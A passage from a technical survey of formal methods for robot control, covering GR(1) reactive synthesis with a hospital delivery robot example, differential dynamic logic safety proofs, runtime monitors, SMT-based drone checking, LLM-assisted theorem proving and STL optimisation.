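The planner's weak point is the number of orders, which in the worst case is the factorial of the number of goals. Ten goals with no binding deadlines have 3,628,800 orders. The planner also discards any solution in which the car must swing wider than the distance limit allows. Each rule has the simple form "reach this region within this interval", and Chatrola and colleagues assume that another program has already reduced the full STL formula to a list of such goals. That program does not account for the car's dynamics, so the car may be unable to satisfy the list even when it could satisfy the original formula.

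*Sampling-Based Planning Under STL Specifications* (2025) instead restricts the dynamics to linear systems. It plans under timed rules with a variant of RRT\*, and its trajectories are dynamically feasible and asymptotically optimal.

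## Controllers that must react to their surroundings, 2006 to 2026

A robot that drives a fixed loop between the pharmacy and the ward cannot answer calls from the kitchen, and it gets stuck if somebody shuts the ward door. Replanning after each surprise can be too late, for example if a door locks after the robot has entered the room. The robot needs a strategy, which gives its next move for every possible history of sensor readings.

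Synthesis finds a strategy by treating the robot and its surroundings as opponents in a game. In each round, the surroundings determine the sensor readings, and then the robot makes a move. The robot wins if the resulting sequence of readings and moves satisfies the formula. A strategy that wins against the worst possible opponent also works with the cooks and nurses, who are not trying to defeat the robot, whenever they call.

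### From Church's problem to GR(1)

In 1957 the logician Alonzo Church asked for a procedure that takes a logical requirement on a circuit's inputs and outputs and either constructs a circuit that meets it or shows that none exists. Büchi and Landweber found one in 1969. Twenty years later, Pnueli and Rosner studied the problem for LTL and proved that solving it can take time doubly exponential in the formula's length, n. If the number of steps grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, it is about four billion for n = 5 and has 309 digits for n = 10.

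Part of this complexity comes from the automaton. On a map without opponents, the planner can use a nondeterministic Büchi automaton because it can choose any accepting run. In a game, the right choice may depend on sensor readings the planner does not have yet. The automaton therefore has to be deterministic, with only one next state for each set of true propositions. Tumova and colleagues note that some LTL formulas have no deterministic Büchi automaton and need another kind, whose size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

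In 2006, Piterman, Pnueli and Sa'ar avoided this construction by restricting the formulas. Their fragment, generalized reactivity of rank 1 or GR(1), covers implications of the form

assumptions about the surroundings ⇒ guarantees by the robot.

Each side consists of

- an initial condition without temporal operators,
- step rules of the form G B, where B relates the present round to the next one, and
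- recurring goals of the form G F B, where B describes a single round.

A step rule for the surroundings can use only the present state and the next sensor readings, while one for the robot can also use the robot's next move, because the robot senses before it moves.

The restriction excludes some useful rules, such as F G ward, "eventually settle in the ward and never leave", because that rule does not specify when the robot must settle. The restriction still allows a rule that the robot must stay in the ward from the moment an alarm sounds. Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas (2009) report in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning* that they could write most of the specifications they encountered in the restricted form, directly or after translation.

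### The hospital with a door sensor

Suppose the delivery robot has a sensor that shows whether the ward door is open, and a receiver for the kitchen's calls. The surroundings control the propositions *open* and *call*. The robot controls its position and a memory variable, *pending*, which is true while it owes the kitchen a visit. The specification is then:

| | Assumptions | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
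| At the start | ¬call | dock ∧ ¬pending |
| In every round | none | the step rules below |
| Again and again | G F open | G F pharmacy ∧ G F ward ∧ G F ¬pending |

The step rules say that the robot is in exactly one place, that it either stays there or moves to a neighbouring place, and that

- G ¬stairwell,
- G ((corridor ∧ X ¬open) ⇒ X ¬ward),
- G ((ward ∧ X ¬open) ⇒ X ward),
- G (X pending ⇔ ((pending ∨ X call) ∧ X ¬kitchen)).

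The two rules about *open* keep the robot from driving through a closed door in either direction. The last rule sets *pending* when a call arrives and clears it when the robot reaches the kitchen. This memory variable is needed because G (call ⇒ F kitchen) is neither a step rule nor a recurring goal. With it, the same requirement can be written as the recurring goal G F ¬pending.

Without the assumption G F open, no controller could satisfy this specification, because the ward door might never open. Under this assumption, the robot can wait in the corridor until the door opens.

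### Computing the winning states

A state of the game is one assignment of true or false to all the variables. The basic operation, Pre(S), collects the states from which the robot can make sure that the next state is in the set S, whatever the sensors show next. For each recurring goal j, the algorithm computes

Zⱼ = μY. ⋁ᵢ νX. [(goalⱼ ∧ Pre(Zⱼ₊₁)) ∨ Pre(Y) ∨ (¬assumptionᵢ ∧ Pre(X))],

where i runs over the recurring assumptions and the goal after the last one is the first again. The symbol μ stands for a least fixed point: start with the empty set and add states until nothing changes. The symbol ν stands for a greatest fixed point: start with all states and remove those that fail the condition. A further greatest fixed point encloses the computation for all the sets Zⱼ together.

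The goalⱼ term in the bracket covers states where the robot has reached its present goal and can go on to the next. Pre(Y) covers states from which it can get one step closer to that goal. The ¬assumptionᵢ term covers states where the robot can keep going while an assumption about its surroundings does not hold.

The ward door shows why the algorithm needs that last part. States with the robot in the ward enter Y first. A robot in the corridor in front of a closed door cannot be sure of entering the ward in the next round, so a simple backward search would stop there. But the robot can wait in the corridor and enter when the door opens. If the door never opens, the assumption G F open is false, so the implication is true. The algorithm therefore adds the corridor with the door closed to Y, and later the corridor with the door open and the other rooms.

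When the sets stop changing, the algorithm checks whether the robot can win from every permitted starting state. If so, it extracts a strategy by recording when each state entered Y and choosing moves to states that entered earlier. If the formula has only step rules, a single greatest fixed point is enough. Shields for learned controllers solve a similar game.

The 2006 algorithm has three nested loops of at most N rounds each, where N is the number of states, so Kress-Gazit and colleagues cite a bound on its computation that grows with N³. *Timing Semantics for Abstraction and Execution of Synthesized High-Level Robot Control*, by Raman, Piterman and colleagues, gives a bound of m · n · N² for a later version, where m is the number of recurring assumptions and n the number of recurring goals. *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025) likewise counts a quadratic number of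 Pre operations, and notes that each operation also takes time.

A polynomial in N can still be enormous, because N doubles with every true-or-false variable. Forty variables give 2⁴⁰, or about 10¹², states. At a billion operations per second, N² operations would take about 38 million years. This is the worst case, and synthesis tools usually do much better by storing whole sets of states as binary decision diagrams, which are graphs that represent repeated parts only once. The savings depend on how the variables interact and on the order in which the diagram tests them.

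How an engineer writes down the same facts therefore matters. The hospital's six places can be six variables, exactly one of which is true, or a single number, which the computer stores in three bits. In *Realizability Is Not Enough*, Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) compared these two encodings for a robot's actions. The numbered version was usually faster, but using fewer variables did not reliably produce a smaller controller or smaller diagrams.

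### Searching, herding and walking

Kress-Gazit and colleagues connected the game to continuous motion. In their first example, a robot searches four of the twelve regions in a building for Nemo. If it finds him, it must stay and turn its camera on. If he disappears, it must turn the camera off and resume the search. The specification assumes that the robot's Nemo sensor can change value only in those four regions. Synthesis produces an automaton that chooses the next region from the current state and the sensor reading, and a feedback controller drives the robot there. The robot can change its destination partway through a region, whereas in the 2007 version of the method, *Where's Waldo?*, it checked its sensor only when it entered a region.

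In a larger example with 35 regions, a robot uses a bone, a piece of yarn and a flute to lead dogs, cats and mice to separate meeting points. Ten rules specify which animal has priority, which ones the robot may lead together and where it may not take them. The robot must handle whichever animals appear, in any order, and the synthesised controller follows all ten rules without anyone programming each case.

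The same method works for teams if each robot treats the others as part of its surroundings. When a second robot must join the first wherever the first finds Nemo, the first robot's radio messages become sensor readings for the second, whose automaton has 55 states. The method does not cover tasks such as two robots entering a room at exactly the same time. In 2009, an ordinary desktop computer could compute an automaton with a few hundred states in a few seconds and one with 50,000 states in about an hour. The researchers assumed perfect sensors throughout.

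In *Reactive High-level Behavior Synthesis for an Atlas Humanoid Robot* (2016), Maniatopoulos, Schillinger, Pong and colleagues applied reactive synthesis to Atlas, a humanoid robot built by Boston Dynamics. Their software, *vigir behavior synthesis*, compiles a user's request into LTL and synthesises a state machine that calls skills from an existing library. The state machine determines which skill comes next and what to do when one fails, but programmers wrote the skills by hand. A proof about the state machine can therefore show that Atlas will not attempt a grasp before completing the required step, but not that it will keep its balance while reaching.

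Conner, who also worked on the Atlas study, extended this approach with colleagues in 2026. Users describe each skill's possible outcomes, starting conditions and effects in a configuration file, and the software generates most of the formula from it. In one simulation, a robot had to fetch butter and bread from a closed fridge and a closed pantry. The synthesised controller opened both and put the food on the table, using existing program modules for picking up and placing objects. In a version of the river-crossing puzzle with a farmer, a wolf, a goat and corn, the controller got everything across two rivers even though the researchers repeatedly made crossings fail. They also used synthesised controllers to fly a quadcopter.

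### Winning by breaking an assumption

An implication is true when its left side is false, so the robot can also win by making an assumption fail. Suppose the pharmacist operates the switch for the ward door and cannot reach it while serving the robot. The specification then includes another assumption, that if the robot is in the pharmacy and the ward door is closed, the door is still closed in the next round. A controller could now send the robot to the pharmacy while the door is closed and keep it there. The door then never opens, so the assumption G F open is false and the robot wins without delivering anything to the ward.

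Synthesis software often uses a stricter reading of the implication that excludes some of these cases. Under this reading, the robot must obey its own step rules for as long as the step rules for its surroundings have held, even if a recurring assumption fails later. For example, a robot waiting in the pharmacy must still stay out of the stairwell, but it need not leave the pharmacy, because its recurring goals still apply only if the recurring assumptions hold.

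Engineers can test for this problem before they build the controller. They remove the robot's own rules and replace its goals with one that is always false. If the robot can still win, it must be forcing an assumption to fail. Researchers call a specification well-separated if the robot cannot win this way. Conner and colleagues include the test in their software, which can also narrow the problem to a small set of assumptions. In the hospital, these would be G F open and the rule about the pharmacist.

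Other researchers change the synthesis algorithm to look for a controller that does not exploit the loophole. Conner and colleagues instead check the finished strategy. Their program explores the strategy's states and looks for deadlocks, incorrect use of the skills, and states from which the robot can no longer reach its goal. If it confirms a defect, the software does not turn the strategy into an executable controller.

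Their experiments show that this check is necessary. They compared several ways of expressing that a failed action may succeed on another attempt. One assumes that retries are fair and uses a memory variable to record which completions are still outstanding. With this version, synthesis could report success but return a strategy that entered a cycle from which it could not reach the goal. Within the computing limits they set, only a simpler version without the memory variable produced executable controllers in all six comparisons and with both encodings.

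### When no controller exists

If the robot cannot win, the specification is unrealizable. Kress-Gazit and colleagues say this can happen because the rules contradict each other, the map lacks a connection between two places, or the surroundings can prevent the robot from succeeding.

The researchers ran into a contradiction while writing the herding rules. One rule required the robot to start leading a dog when it sensed one, unless it was already leading a cat. Another required it to start leading a cat unless it was already leading a mouse, and a third forbade it to lead a dog and a cat together. If a dog and a cat appeared at the same time, the robot could not obey all three rules, so synthesis produced no controller. They changed the rule for cats to give dogs priority.

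A person can find such a mistake by reading through ten rules, but with a hundred, the message "unrealizable" is of little help. Raman and Kress-Gazit worked on explaining such failures, and LTLMoP, a toolkit that accepts tasks in structured English, reports a cause to the user. An ideal explanation lists only the rules needed to produce the conflict, such as the three about dogs and cats. When the surroundings can prevent the robot from succeeding, a strategy that prevents it is also an explanation. In the hospital example without G F open, that strategy is to keep the ward door shut.

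An engineer who understands the conflict can revise the task, add an assumption or give the robot another skill. In the hospital, this means dropping the ward from the round, assuming that the door keeps opening (G F open) or fitting the robot with a device that presses the door button. Adding an assumption takes the least work but can be misleading. G F open makes the specification realizable even if the real door is locked permanently, in which case the proof does not apply to the real building.

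In *Automatic Encoding and Repair of Reactive High-Level Tasks*, Pacheck, Konidaris and Kress-Gazit automate the search for missing skills. Their software uses sensor data to build a logical description of the robot's existing skills, including unreliable outcomes such as a fork slipping from the gripper and landing on the plate instead of beside it. If the user's task is infeasible, the software suggests new skills that would make it possible.

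A robot may stop when its surroundings break an assumption. If the Nemo sensor comes on in a region where the specification says it cannot, the automaton has no transition for that reading. *INPROVF* (2025) uses large language models to repair robot controllers after such violations. The specification may also change, for example when the hospital closes a corridor or adds a room to the round. Livingston (2015) developed algorithms that incrementally update an existing strategy when the step rules or recurring goals change.

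### Actions that take time

In the game, the robot finishes each move before the next sensor readings arrive. When the ward door opens, a robot in the corridor reaches the ward in the same round. A real robot may need twenty seconds to get there, and the door may close after ten. If this keeps happening, the robot never gets in, even though the door opens repeatedly, as the specification assumes.

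Raman and colleagues compare three ways of dealing with this. The method of Kress-Gazit and colleagues treats actions as instantaneous. If a move to another room also requires the robot to turn on its camera, the robot drives first and turns on the camera when it arrives. A robot that must film a person as soon as it senses one may therefore cross a room before it reacts. If the camera takes time to start, the robot is also briefly in the new room with its camera off, which synthesis never checked.

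One remedy is to divide the actions into slow and fast ones and start them together. A transition then passes through an intermediate state in which the camera is already on but the robot is still in the old room. Raman and colleagues change the Pre operation so that it rejects transitions with an unsafe intermediate state. This adds little computation, but the robot ignores changes in its surroundings while it is moving.

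Their most general method separates starting an action from finishing it. The robot controls a variable that means "drive to the ward", and a sensor reports "arrived in the ward". The specification assumes that every action the robot starts eventually finishes unless the robot cancels it. The robot can then react at any time, and the proof holds for actions of any finite length. However, each action needs an additional sensor variable, and each of these variables can double the number of states.

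The test case for comparing the methods is a building where the robot must pass through one of two rooms at several points on its way to a goal. A stop sign can appear in either room of a pair, but not both at once. If synthesis treats actions as instantaneous, it finds a controller. But during execution, the sign can switch rooms whenever the robot sets off for the free one, so the robot keeps turning around and never leaves the start. If the robot instead ignores changes while it moves, it can enter a room after the sign has appeared there. If synthesis treats the start and finish of each action as separate events, it correctly reports that the specification is unrealizable. The specification becomes realizable under the assumption that no sign appears in a room while the robot is on its way there.

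Raman and colleagues report the following results for this example, using the synthesis tool slugs on a 1.3 GHz processor:

| Treatment of actions | Rules in the specification | Synthesis time | Automaton states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instantaneous | 40 | 0.12 s | 98 |
| Slow and fast | 46 | 0.14 s | 98 |
| Separate start and finish | 100 | 2.18 s | 552 |

The general method took about 18 times as long as the one with instantaneous actions. Engineers can reduce that time by using the general method only for actions whose timing affects the rules. In this example, the robot also has to wave in one room, and the researchers could treat waving as instantaneous because no other rule depended on when it finished.

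### Solving short games one after another

By 2010, Wongpiromsarn, Topcu and Murray had proposed receding-horizon synthesis, and they published a journal paper on it in 2012. The method replaces one long game with a series of short ones, so the robot's current strategy covers only the next part of the task.

Suppose the corridor to the ward has 20 segments, and trolleys may block any of them. Each state of the full game records which segment the robot is in and whether each of the 20 segments is blocked, which gives 20 × 2²⁰, or about 21 million, states. A short game covers only the robot's current segment and the next one, so it has 2 × 2² = 8 states, and 19 such games cover the corridor.

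The short strategies form a correct controller only if they fit together. The engineer first divides the states into groups and orders the groups by how close they are to the goal. In each short game, the robot starts in one group and has to reach a closer one. Because there are finitely many groups, a robot that keeps winning these games eventually reaches the goal. If the task has several recurring goals, each goal needs its own ordering of groups.

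The engineer also needs an invariant, a condition that holds at the start of every short game and that the robot must preserve until the next one begins. Without it, the robot could win one game but make the next unwinnable, for example by reaching the next segment with too little charge to continue. If every short game is realizable with the invariant, every run of the combined controller satisfies the full specification under the same assumptions.

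Tumova and colleagues note that methods that avoid analysing the whole problem at once often give weaker completeness guarantees. Here, a poor choice of groups or invariant can make a short game unrealizable even though the robot could win the full game. For example, a robot that looks one segment ahead will not find a way round a trolley if the only detour starts three segments back.

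## Proving the control program safe, 2008 to 2026

When a hospital keeps the control program that came with its robot, engineers have to verify that program instead of synthesising a new one. If the rule is "never hit anything", a finite map is of little use, because whether the robot stops in time depends on its speed, its brakes and how often the program reads its sensors. The model has to include both the program and the robot's motion, a combination called a hybrid system. The program sets an acceleration, the robot moves for a while according to differential equations, and then the program sets the acceleration again. In 2008 André Platzer published differential dynamic logic (dL), a logic for proving statements about hybrid systems.

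### Programs that contain motion

In dL, one writes the system as a hybrid program, using a few kinds of statement:

- x := θ gives x the value θ, and x := \* gives it an arbitrary value.
- ?F checks whether F is true and aborts the run if it is not.
- α; β runs α and then β, α ∪ β runs one of the two, and α\* repeats α any number of times.
- {x′ = θ & Q} lets x change at the rate θ for any length of time, provided that Q stays true.

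Suppose the delivery robot drives down the corridor towards a wall at position o. Its own position is x and its speed v. It can accelerate at a rate A and brake at a rate b, and the program makes a new decision at least every ε seconds:

((a := −b ∪ (?v = 0; a := 0) ∪ (?safe; a := A)); t := 0; {x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε})\*

In every round the robot may brake, stay where it is if it has already stopped, or accelerate if a condition called *safe* holds. Then it moves. Without the limit t ≤ ε, the program might never run again and the robot could accelerate into the wall.

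The program deliberately doesn't specify which option the robot takes. A real path planner chooses based on its goal, and a proof that covers every option covers whichever one the planner chooses. The hospital can later install a better planner without a new proof, as long as that planner accelerates only when *safe* holds.

The formula [α]F means that F is true after every run of α, and ⟨α⟩F that F is true after at least one. The safety claim for the corridor is

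v = 0 ∧ x < o → [program] x < o.

The loop can end after any round and the motion can end at any moment, so "after every run" includes every moment of the drive.

### Invariants without solutions

A proof in dL takes the program apart. To prove something about α ∪ β, for example, one proves it for α and for β separately. A loop needs an invariant, and here it is that the margin

m = o − x − v²/(2b)

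is positive. The last term is the braking distance, so a positive margin means that the robot can still stop before the wall. This is true at the start and it implies x < o. It remains to show that no round of the loop makes the margin zero or negative.

On a straight line one could solve the equations of motion and check. A differential invariant makes this unnecessary: if a quantity's rate of change is never negative, the quantity never falls below its starting value, and the rate can be read directly off the differential equations. While the robot brakes, x′ = v and v′ = −b, so

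m′ = −v − 2v(−b)/(2b) = −v + v = 0.

Braking does not change the margin, and showing this does not require calculating the robot's position at time t. A barrier function is a similar invariant that the controller actively enforces.

The technique matters more when the robot turns, because the solutions then contain sines and cosines, which make the arithmetic undecidable. *On Provably Safe Obstacle Avoidance for Autonomous Robotic Ground Vehicles* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and Platzer, 2013) therefore replaces the heading angle with a direction vector (d₁, d₂), which changes at the rates −ωd₂ and ωd₁ when the robot turns at the rate ω. The rate of change of d₁² + d₂² is −2ωd₁d₂ + 2ωd₁d₂ = 0, so the vector keeps its length of 1 on any curve, and neither coordinate of the robot's position can change faster than v. However the robot steers, it stays inside a square around its last position whose half-width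 is the distance it has driven since. A stopping distance calculated for a straight line is therefore also enough on an arc.

Once the programs and equations are gone, only formulas of real-number arithmetic remain. An algorithm called quantifier elimination can decide all of them, but its running time can be doubly exponential. People often have to simplify the formulas by hand before the computer can finish.

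### Room to stop

The condition *safe* follows from the same margin. While the robot accelerates, the margin falls at the rate (A/b + 1)v. Before the next decision the robot drives at most εv + Aε²/2, so the margin falls by at most (A/b + 1) times that distance. The robot may therefore accelerate only if

distance > v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv).

In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) prove that this rule prevents every collision with a stationary obstacle. A robot travelling at 1 m/s that brakes at 2 m/s² needs 0.25 m to stop. If it accelerates at 1 m/s² during a reaction time of 0.1 s, it first drives 0.105 m and reaches 1.1 m/s, which adds 0.0525 m to its braking distance. The total is 0.4075 m, or about 41 cm.

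A rule based only on braking distance would let this robot accelerate 30 cm from the wall. A tenth of a second later it would be 19.5 cm away and need 30 cm to stop, so it would hit the wall at about 0.66 m/s. Mitsch and colleagues analysed the dynamic window algorithm of 1997, which chooses among pairs of speed and turning rate from which the robot can still stop. The published version of the algorithm left out the robot's reaction time.

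A robot cannot prevent somebody in a corridor from walking into it, so the 2013 proofs use a weaker property called passive safety, which requires the robot to have stopped before any collision happens. It assumes only that nobody moves faster than some speed V. A passively safe robot can still stop right in front of someone who has no time to react. Passive friendly safety also requires the robot to leave people enough room to stop, given their reaction time τ and braking rate b₀. The proof of this property needs the operator ⟨ ⟩ because it has to show that the person has at least one way to avoid the collision.

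The table applies the rules to the same robot, with V = 1.5 m/s, τ = 0.5 s and b₀ = 3 m/s²:

| What the robot allows for | Change to the formula | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary obstacles | none | 0.41 m |
| A person walking towards it | add V(ε + (v + Aε)/b) | 1.38 m |
| The same, with a position error of up to 10 cm | add 0.1 m | 1.48 m |
| A person walking towards it, and brakes at 80% strength | replace b with 0.8b | 1.66 m |
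| Room for the person to stop as well | add V²/(2b₀) + τV | 2.51 m |

These distances are cautious because they allow for anyone nearby turning and walking straight at the robot at full speed. Half a metre from a person, the robot must brake unless it is driving at less than about 0.28 m/s. To simplify the arithmetic, Mitsch and colleagues also measure distance as the larger of the two coordinate differences, which increases the required distance by up to 41% when the obstacle lies diagonally ahead. They suggest that more specific models of obstacles, such as pedestrians, could reduce the caution.

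A robot that never moves is passively safe, so the later work also proves that the robot can reach its goal if it makes the right choices. On a straight lane, it can stop inside a goal region if the region is longer than V_g ε + V_g²/(2b), where V_g is its top speed on the approach. At 0.5 m/s, that length is about 11 cm. At a crossing, the robot can get past another vehicle if that vehicle never drops below some minimum speed, since otherwise the vehicle could stay on the crossing forever.

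The proofs used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for dL. In 2013 it carried out 85% of the steps automatically, but the researchers had to supply the invariants, which they call crucial. Its successor, KeYmaera X, needs a 12-line script for the stationary case. It expands the script into 30,355 elementary steps and takes 89 seconds, 74 of them on arithmetic. The script for the crossing has 234 lines. These figures don't include the work of finding the right model and invariant.

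### A scalpel that slipped past a corner

A proof attempt can also find a fault that testing has missed. In *Certifying the Safe Design of a Virtual Fixture Control Algorithm*, Kouskoulas, Renshaw and colleagues (2013) examined a research robot for surgery at the base of the skull, where the eye sockets, ear canals and major arteries and nerves are close together (Carnegie Mellon University, 2013). The surgeon and the robot hold the tool together. Before the operation, the surgeon uses flat boundaries to mark out the volume the tool may move in. The robot senses how hard the surgeon pushes, converts the force into a velocity and resists when the tool comes near a boundary. Its designers had already tested it in a procedure on a cadaver.

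Within a slow zone of width D along each boundary, the algorithm reduced the tool's velocity perpendicular to that boundary. At a distance d from the boundary, it removed the fraction 1 − d/D of that velocity, so a tool at the boundary could slide along it but not cross it. With several boundaries, the algorithm made these corrections one after another.

This fails where two boundaries meet at an acute angle. Suppose they form a 30-degree wedge, and the tool slides along the lower one towards the edge at 10 mm/s. The lower boundary needs no correction, because the tool moves parallel to it. Close to the edge, the algorithm corrects for the upper boundary by removing the 5 mm/s component of velocity directed into it. The remaining motion is parallel to the upper boundary, which slopes down towards the edge, so the tool moves through the lower boundary at about 4.3 mm/s. The algorithm has already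 dealt with the lower boundary and does not check it again. The designers had noticed an irregularity at acute angles but did not know whether it mattered in practice. Kouskoulas and colleagues found the counterexample when they could not complete one case of their safety proof.

Delay caused a separate problem. The robot's controller could take up to 18.2 milliseconds to respond, and a tool moving at 55 mm/s covers a millimetre in that time. If the slow zone is narrow enough, the tool can cross it before the robot reacts. The researchers' first model left out this delay, and KeYmaera proved that model safe for a single boundary.

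The corrected algorithm predicts the tool's path until the next decision, using the surgeon's force and how fast it is changing. If the path would cross a boundary, the algorithm multiplies the whole velocity by a factor k between 0 and 1. Every point of the slowed path lies on a straight line between the tool's starting point and a point of the original path. If both points are on the safe side of a flat boundary, so is everything between them. Slowing the tool for one boundary therefore can't push it through another, and the algorithm can check the boundaries in any order and keep the smallest factor. The drawback is that the surgeon also feels resistance to sideways movement whenever the algorithm slows the tool.

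The proof holds for any number of flat boundaries at any angles. Ten cases of force feedback, seven of safety control and two ways of combining them make 140 main branches, and the proof has 156,024 steps in total. The researchers wrote by hand the script that guides the proof, and a laptop takes 70 minutes to check the proof. *Formal Methods for Robotic System Control Software* (Kouskoulas, Platzer and Kazanzides, 2013) works through a simpler version with one boundary for engineers who want to learn the method.

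The result still depends on simplifications. The model replaces the robot's nonlinear response to force with a constant and assumes that the force changes at a steady rate between decisions. It also assumes that the surgeon has put the boundaries in the right places.

### Checking that the robot still fits the model

The braking rate of 2 m/s² is an assumption about the delivery robot's tyres and floor. ModelPlex, a method that Mitsch and Platzer developed, turns such assumptions into checks that run on the robot. A hybrid program can't serve as a check directly because it contains open choices and differential equations, so ModelPlex uses KeYmaera X to derive a plain arithmetic formula from it and prove the formula correct. The formula compares the values before and after a step and is true only if the model allows that step.

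One such formula serves as a monitor, checking the planner's decisions before they reach the motors. In the corridor, it accepts a decision if the robot brakes, stays stopped, or accelerates with enough distance ahead to satisfy the rule. Suppose an untested planner issues a command to accelerate when the robot is moving at 1 m/s and a wall is 35 cm ahead. The rule requires 41 cm, so the monitor rejects the command and the robot brakes, stopping within 25 cm. The proof therefore covers even an unverified planner, as long as the monitor and the brakes work.

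Other formulas check the motion itself. If the robot brakes from 1 m/s on a wet floor and is still moving at 0.88 m/s after a tenth of a second, the reading doesn't fit the model, in which the speed should be 0.8 m/s. The monitor can then trigger an emergency stop, but with this grip the robot needs 42 cm to stop. If it began braking 30 cm from the wall, it will hit the wall. Engineers can avoid this by putting the weakest braking they expect into the model, but the robot must then keep longer distances everywhere. They also have to allow for measurement error, or ordinary sensor noise will keep stopping the robot.

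Another gap is that these formulas use exact real numbers, while a processor rounds. VeriPhy, which Bohrer and colleagues presented in 2018, generates an executable controller from a dL model and extends the safety proof to the machine code. The controller calculates with intervals guaranteed to contain the exact values, and VeriPhy translates it to machine code with a compiler that has been proved correct. If the outside planner's command fails the check, the controller uses a verified fallback. Bohrer and colleagues ran the generated controller and monitors on commodity robot hardware. The guarantee still assumes that the sensors report correctly.

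Researchers are now applying this combination to larger software. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) uses dL to model a vehicle that follows waypoints, and monitors the corresponding controller in Autoware, open-source software for self-driving vehicles.

### Searching every scenario up to a limit

Teams without someone who can find an invariant can use a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which takes less expertise. Given a formula with logical connectives and arithmetic, the solver looks for values that make it true or shows that there are none. To check a robot, engineers write a formula describing a robot that starts in a given state, moves by given rules for at most k steps and breaks the requirement. Any values the solver finds describe a failure, and if it shows that there are none, the robot cannot fail within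 k steps of the model.

*Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Ul Ain, Kole and colleagues, 2026) applies this to single-drone missions. The drone's mission policy is fixed, while the positions of obstacles, the shapes of no-fly zones and the altitude limits are unknowns in the formula. The model follows the drone step by step through a bounded space as its battery runs down, and includes an emergency state for a drone that can no longer recover safely. The solver searches for surroundings and a flight that together break the mission's requirements. If it finds any, the engineer gets the exact layout and trajectory and can replay the failure.

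Random simulation can easily miss such a layout. Suppose three obstacles can occupy any of 4,000 cells, which gives about 10.7 billion arrangements, and five of them make the mission fail. A million random simulations would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of including one of the five. If the solver finishes, it either finds a failing arrangement or shows that none exists.

When it rules them out, the result applies only within the limits in the formula. A policy that is safe with up to three no-fly zones may fail with a fourth, and the check misses any failure that needs one more step than the formula allows. The step limit matters less for a drone, whose battery ends every flight, than for a robot that makes its rounds indefinitely. The lack of physics is a more serious problem, because a model that moves the drone in steps does not account for gusts of wind or for turns that the drone is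 flying too fast to make. Kouskoulas and colleagues had rejected automatic tools of this general kind for the surgical robot because each run would have covered only a fixed number of boundaries. Their own proof covers any number, but a person had to construct it.

### Language models as proof writers

In 2026 that division of labour began to change. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5 write proof scripts for KeYmaera X. GPT-5 analyses the problem and proposes a script. KeYmaera X runs the script and reports where it fails, and GPT-5 summarises the lessons from the failed attempt and tries again. A mistaken script only wastes an attempt, because KeYmaera X accepts only what follows from its axioms.

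The researchers prepared five difficult problems and allowed up to eight runs and 24 dollars' worth of model calls for each. KeYmaera X's own automation solved none of them. GPT-5 solved two when it received the full record of its earlier attempts, and all five when it worked from its own summaries. One of the five, a cooling system for a nuclear plant, had taken a human expert three days.

Another problem involved predators and prey. A forest department may release animals at unpredictable intervals and has to keep both populations above a minimum forever. The proof depends on noticing that the two populations can balance each other exactly, and that the department can restore this balance each time it acts. The most common rule for differential invariants doesn't directly prove that the balance lasts, so the script has to use a rarer one. GPT-5 produced a complete 49-line script, including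 the kind of step that Mitsch and colleagues had to supply by hand in 2013.

Kabra and colleagues also used the system to work out which control actions are safe, and succeeded on four of the five problems. The sample is small and none of the problems involves a robot, although one concerns a train's brakes. The method should carry over to robots in principle, since nothing in the pipeline is specific to the individual problems.

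In these proofs, people still wrote the model and the safety claim. *Can Large Language Models Autoformalize Kinematics?* (2025) examines whether language models can write the equations of motion. KeYmaera X can't detect mistakes in those equations. If they leave out the controller's delay, as the first model of the surgical robot did, KeYmaera X will still accept a proof that is correct for the equations but doesn't apply to the real robot.

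## Timed rules solved as optimisation problems, 2014 to 2026

The proofs in dL hold whichever motion a planner chooses, so they do not help it choose one that reaches the ward within 60 seconds. STL can express that deadline. Maler and Ničković introduced the logic in 2004 to monitor signals, and in 2014 a group around Vasumathi Raman began to use it for planning. *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Raman, Donzé and colleagues, 2017) describes the method in full.

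The unknowns in this kind of planning are the robot's state and motor command at each of N time steps. The equations of motion become constraints that link each state to the next, and the rule adds further constraints. An optimisation program, called a solver, then searches for values that satisfy all the constraints, without listing the states the robot might visit. The seven-jointed arm that would need 10¹⁴ grid cells has 14 state variables, so a 200-step plan has only 2,800 unknown state values.

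Robustness reduces "this run satisfies the rule" to a condition on a single number, which a solver can handle. An engineer can require that number to be at least zero and minimise something else, such as energy, or can maximise the number itself. Belta and Sadraddini (2019), in *Formal Methods for Control Synthesis*, compare the two approaches on a simulated two-dimensional system that has to stay in one square for three consecutive steps, visit another square later and avoid a rectangle throughout. The plan with the least control effort has robustness 0 and touches only the edges of the squares, so even a slight error could break the rule. The plan with the highest robustness, 2.5, goes through the centres of the squares, which are 5 units wide.

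The rule also determines how long the plan must be. The required length is the sum of the upper ends of the rule's nested intervals. For the response to a kitchen call, F[0,600] G[0,300] kitchen, the plan must cover 600 + 300 = 900 seconds.

### From operators to inequalities

Suppose the robot drives along the corridor, p_t is its position in metres at step t, and it has arrived at the ward once it passes the 23-metre mark. Raman and colleagues give every such inequality a variable z_t at every step, which can only be 0 or 1, and add two constraints:

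p_t − 23 ≤ M z_t − ε

23 − p_t ≤ M (1 − z_t) − ε

Here ε is a tiny positive number and M is larger than any distance in the building, say 100. If z_t is 1, the second line requires the robot to be past the mark, and the first requires only that it be less than 100 m past it, which is always true. If z_t is 0, the first line requires the robot to be short of the mark, and the second has no effect. So z_t is 1 exactly when the robot has arrived. Engineers call this the big-M method.

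The temporal operators combine these variables. For an interval with m time steps, the variable z of the whole formula obeys

- for "always": z ≤ z_t for every step t, and z ≥ z₁ + … + z_m − (m − 1),
- for "eventually": z ≥ z_t for every step t, and z ≤ z₁ + … + z_m.

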